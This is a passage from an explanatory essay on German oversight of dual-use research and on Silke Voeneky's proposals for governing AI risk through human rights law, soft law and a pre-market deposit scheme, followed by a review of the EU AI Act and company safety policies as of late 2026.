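The voluntary system partly addresses her criticism. She was writing about research ethics committees that take on misuse as an extra task, but most of the institutions now have a body that specialises in it. The KEFs' list of questions also includes whether they need outside expertise. But the conflict of interest remains, because scientists still judge other scientists, often at their own university. The DFG and the Leopoldina continue to reply that legislation has limited effect because methods change and results are hard to predict. Those difficulties are a reason to keep a law flexible, as the Council had tried to do.

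A statute would not automatically solve the problems Salloch describes, because a national commission would also need scientists as members and access to security information. Still, the government could more easily arrange security clearance and independent members for one commission than for 122 committees. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, which draws on Salloch's work, recommends that countries use both, with local committees screening projects and a national panel advising on the difficult ones.

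### German law by late 2026

As of late 2026, Germany appears to have no statute on DURC and no central DURC commission. Scientists who work with dangerous pathogens must still follow the Genetic Engineering Act, the Infection Protection Act, the War Weapons Control Act and export rules, among other laws. State higher education laws in Brandenburg, Hesse, Lower Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein require the involvement of research ethics committees.

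Political attention has meanwhile shifted from terrorists towards foreign states. In December 2025, the federal research ministry, the state science ministries and the main research organisations agreed on key points for a national platform for research security, according to the University of Jena's *Establishment of a national platform for research safety*. The platform's stated purpose is to protect research, partnerships and infrastructure against risks. Deciding whether an experiment is too dangerous to carry out is a separate task, which remains with scientists and their KEFs. The Leopoldina has announced that the Joint Committee, which supports them, now has a mandate until 2030.

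## From biosecurity to AI, 2018 to 2026

Voeneky first linked biosecurity to AI in October 2015, while a visiting fellow at Harvard Law School. Her book plan, *Existential Risks, the Precautionary Principle, and Human Rights* (Voeneky 2015), grouped AI with geoengineering and some biotechnology as research that people feared could threaten humanity's survival. Her biological example was gain-of-function experiments, and she cited the German Ethics Council's opinion on them.

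The plan also identified a legal problem, which is that no general rule of international law requires states to take precautions against every catastrophic risk. The precautionary principle binds states mainly through particular environmental treaties, such as the 2000 Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms. Voeneky therefore asked whether a general duty to take precautions could follow from human rights.

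### Human rights and catastrophic risk

In the book chapter *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks*, Voeneky (2018) argued that existing human rights law could be a foundation for governing risks that threaten to kill all or most people. She focused on risks from science and technology because humans create them and are fully responsible for the damage. According to the University of Freiburg's *Aims and Purposes*, her research group there would use ethical principles to fill gaps in the law, provided that those principles fit the international legal order.

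The argument rests on the state's duty to protect life and health. Voeneky cited the philosopher Robert Nozick for the idea that if people have a right not to be harmed, others can also have a duty not to increase their risk of harm. Human rights treaties do not bind companies directly, but they can oblige states to regulate companies whose work is especially risky. She argued that this obligation covers what companies do abroad. Schmidt and Vöneky (2021) acknowledged in *Neue Wege zur adaptiven Regulierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Technologien* that other lawyers dispute this.

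In her 2018 chapter, Voeneky treated superhuman AI as an event with low probability but potentially catastrophic impact, much as she had treated an engineered pandemic. Her argument for a duty to act does not depend on the probability being low, and it is stronger if superhuman AI has become more likely since then.

Voeneky preferred human rights to a utilitarian standard, under which a state would choose whatever is likely to produce the greatest total benefit. She thought both approaches were reasonable, but that rights were better suited to these risks. Rights are already law, and courts can enforce them. They also identify the interests at stake, including the researcher's freedom, and give people a claim to take part in decisions that affect them. A utilitarian calculation often lacks the necessary numbers, because nobody can quantify the risk that criminals will misuse an AI system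 or the eventual benefits of basic research.

The last reason is weaker than it looks, because Voeneky's own approach needs similar estimates. She wrote that the justified limits on research depend on how likely and severe the harm is, and she accepted risk-benefit assessment as part of proportionality. Rights add a constraint on the result, so a state could not justify exposing some people to grave danger merely because others would gain more. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, shared her concern about participation and called on existential risk researchers to democratise the field's policy recommendations.

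The legal advantage is also smaller in the two countries that lead in AI. The United States is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but denies, as Voeneky noted, that the Covenant's right to life obliges it to protect people against private parties. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. Her argument could still rely on customary law there, but customary law is much less clear than a treaty about what a state that hosts AI companies must do.

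Another difficulty is that human rights protect individuals, and people who do not yet exist may have none. Voeneky replied that many children born today will live for more than 70 years, so states must consider at least that period. That period is enough for most practical purposes, since any catastrophe within it would kill people who already have rights. A utilitarian who counts future generations would still give extinction far more weight than this approach does.

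### Limits on AI research

In *Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Vöneky (2020) applied this approach to AI in general. She regarded AI systems as tools for which their makers and users remain responsible. She wanted people to keep control of the most serious decisions, so that a judge rather than an AI system decides a defendant's fate. She argued that this requires state regulation wherever human rights are at serious risk.

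Voeneky analyses AI research in the same steps as the German debate on pathogens. The Covenant protects research as part of freedom of thought and expression, and states may set proportionate limits on it to protect life, health or privacy, or to prevent discrimination. On this reasoning, a duty to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities would be easier to justify than a ban on building it.

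Voeneky extended the argument to a "fast take-off", in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it is superintelligent. She was unsure whether this would happen within our lifetime, but thought that superintelligent AI, if possible, would be a significant risk to humanity. She therefore argued that states should look for proportionate rules even for scenarios that are hard to predict. Her argument here relied on proportionality, whereas her writing on biosecurity had relied on precaution.

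In the 2020 article, Voeneky did not say what those rules should be. She did not define a class of AI research of concern, as the Ethics Council had done for the life sciences, or propose requiring anyone to seek advice before starting a project.

Voeneky compared AI with biotechnology as a whole. Biotechnology had several treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Cartagena Protocol, while AI had no general treaty. But the Biological Weapons Convention does not limit peaceful research, so biology had no adequate treaty on dual-use research to serve as a model for AI.

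Voeneky rejected the common claim that law must lag behind technology. Germany had changed its road traffic law in 2017 to allow highly automated driving, and states had amended the international rules on steering and braking. She thought the main obstacle to regulating AI was a lack of political will. The Max Planck Society's 2010 rules had been more pessimistic about law's ability to keep up.

The German traffic law also leaves the important decision to a company. It allows automated driving when the driver uses the function for its "intended purpose", which the manufacturer defines. Voeneky thought this too vague for a rule on a dangerous product.

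### The OECD principles and a new declaration

In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for trustworthy AI. These include fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, and 43 states had endorsed them when Voeneky wrote. She saw advantages in such soft law because states can agree on it quickly, experts can help write it, and it can influence conduct without being binding.

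Voeneky criticised the text, however, for requiring very little. The principles say companies should be accountable and adopt safeguards "appropriate to the context", but do not mention legal liability. The advice to governments is mostly about investment, skills and cooperation. It does not explain what states must do to protect human rights, and she feared that this omission could weaken their existing duties.

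She also questioned who had written the principles. The OECD's group of about 50 experts included people from IBM, Microsoft, Google and Facebook. She suggested consulting three separate groups: experts without financial links to companies, experts who work for companies, and representatives of civil society. Governments could then compare the groups' advice, which would make the influence of companies easier to see. The first group would be hard to fill, though, because companies employ or fund so many of the field's specialists.

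Voeneky proposed that the United Nations or UNESCO adopt a declaration on AI ethics and human rights, and named UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics as a model. She had offered the same model for biosecurity in 2015, noting that states had negotiated the bioethics declaration in 15 months. This is the clearest case of her carrying a proposal over from biology to AI. The new declaration would identify the areas of AI research, development and use that most threaten human rights and set specific rules for them, for example on data from people's brains. The plan does not include company codes, because she counts only rules agreed by states or international organisations as soft law.

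UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. It resembles Voeneky's proposal in form and in its emphasis on human rights, and it covers AI from research through to use. There is no sign that her article prompted it. As with any soft law, states can ignore it without penalty. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time.

### A deposit before market entry

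Voeneky developed her most detailed AI proposal with Thorsten Schmidt, a mathematician at Freiburg. They published it in German in 2021 and in an English handbook in 2022. It would require a company to deposit money as a guarantee before selling a high-risk AI product or service. The idea comes from banking, where regulators require banks to hold capital against losses.

Schmidt and Vöneky thought the two usual methods of regulation both had serious gaps. Companies can evade approval procedures, as Volkswagen and others did with diesel emissions tests. Liability applies only after the damage, and a company can escape part of it by going bankrupt.

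Under their scheme, the law would first define which kinds of product might be high-risk. A commission of independent experts would then use past data and test cases to estimate how much damage each such product could do and how likely that damage was. The commission would set the deposit based on these estimates and the company's finances.

The company would also have to develop a way of testing the product, to a standard set by the commission, and collect data on how it performs after release. The commission would review the deposit regularly, perhaps every year. If the product caused damage, the victims would receive compensation from the deposit. Otherwise, the company would get its money back after perhaps five to ten years.

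The paper uses an algebraic example to explain why a deposit is necessary. A company can invest in one of two AI products, and the riskier one earns more if all goes well. If things go badly, either product will bankrupt the company. Since the company can't lose more than it has, it ignores any damage beyond that.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company will end up with €120 million if the safer product succeeds and €150 million if the riskier one does. Each has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the safer product fails, it will leave €50 million of damage that the company cannot pay for. If the riskier one fails, it will leave €5 billion. A company that simply maximises its expected wealth ignores the size of this damage. It compares 0.9 × 120 = €108 million with 0.9 × 150 = €135 million and chooses the riskier product. It would do the same if the chance of failure were 50 per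 cent, because it would then be comparing €60 million with €75 million.

This result depends on the assumption that the company would go bankrupt if either product failed. If the company still had €80 million after the safer product failed, then at a 50 per cent chance of failure the safer product would be worth €100 million and the riskier one still €75 million, so the company would choose the safer one. The example therefore applies best to companies for which every option carries a risk of ruin.

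Schmidt and Voeneky would base the deposit on the expected loss that the company would leave to others. In the invented case, this is 10 per cent of the unpaid damage, or €5 million for the safer product and €500 million for the riskier one. The company would have to raise the larger sum from investors, who would then have a reason to examine the risk closely.

The deposit would probably change the company's choice, but it would cover only a tenth of the disaster's €5 billion cost. The authors wrote that the capital would ensure compensation for all damage, but that would require a deposit equal to the cost of the worst case, which few companies could afford.

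The experts may also disagree about the probability of failure. The authors would average their estimates, giving more weight to experts who have been more reliable. If one expert's past estimates had a quarter of the variance of another's, the first would receive 80 per cent of the weight, and their respective deposits of €500 million and €100 million would average €420 million. This is sensible for car accidents, where experts can build up a record, but there is no record to compare for a catastrophe that has never happened. The authors suggest other mathematical tools for such cases but do not work out how the commission would use them.

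The authors answered several objections themselves. They expected investors to fund start-ups' deposits, or the state to do so if a product served the common good. They relied on disclosure of interests and a mixed membership to keep the experts independent. Each company's deposit would pay only for the damage that company caused, so careful companies would not have to cover the losses of reckless ones.

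The scheme draws on biology mainly for precedents. The authors cited Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety as evidence that expert commissions work, although in 2014 Voeneky had thought it unsuitable for dual-use research. They preferred a deposit partly because a German plan to make biotechnology companies buy insurance had never taken effect. The proposed AI commission resembles the DURC Commission in that parliament would set the rules for its membership and procedure and it would judge cases individually, but the authors did not present one as the model for the other.

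The scheme is also less cautious than Voeneky's position on dangerous pathogens. It would let a company sell a product whose risks are still unclear if the company has paid the deposit. The authors described the precautionary principle as "rather risk averse" and offered their scheme to supplement preventive rules.

The deposit is least convincing for superhuman AI. The authors argued, plausibly, that companies will pursue such AI because the possible profits are immense and they will ignore losses beyond their own bankruptcy. But nobody could compensate the victims of an existential catastrophe. Companies would also pay the deposit only before market entry, and the authors expressly excluded research and development, so the payment would come too late if a system did serious harm during training or testing. The DURC Commission, by contrast, would have examined an experiment before it began.

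### AI law and company policies by late 2026

Voeneky has continued to work on AI regulation. Her publication list, *Publikationen* (Vöneky, 2025), includes a 2024 chapter with Schmidt on lessons from regulating non-military AI, and a forthcoming chapter on how the EU's AI Act relates to human rights and why international rules for AI should be adaptive. In 2024 she and a co-author spoke about sharing technology internationally in AI and in the search for useful genetic resources, so she still considers the two fields together.

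The law has changed considerably since her 2020 article. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an AI treaty for signature that year. Woll (2025) contrasts the Act, which authorities can enforce with sanctions, with the treaty, which relies on cooperation and political accountability.

The AI Act shares some features with Schmidt and Voeneky's scheme. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) describes the Act's adaptive elements, including real-world testing and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try new systems under supervision. The Act also created a panel of independent scientists to advise on the most capable models. But it does not require a deposit. Schmidt and Voeneky had criticised the 2021 draft for having no approval procedure and letting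 many companies check their own compliance, and the final Act kept this approach.

The law differs more from her human rights argument in how it treats research. The AI Act exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. It also generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The Council of Europe's treaty has a similar exemption. In her 2020 article, Voeneky argued that research itself may need proportionate limits. The exemptions protect much harmless work, but they leave little legal control over dangerous experiments inside a laboratory.

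Companies partly fill this gap with safety policies that state what precautions they will take as their models become more capable. In Voeneky's terms, these are private rules, not soft law. Like the codes of the German research organisations, they are voluntary, but a company that writes one profits from the work it restricts.

A company can also withdraw its promises, as the AI developer Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Such promises are hard to keep because a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. A statute could require every developer it covers to pause, but competitors in other countries could continue unless their governments adopted similar rules.
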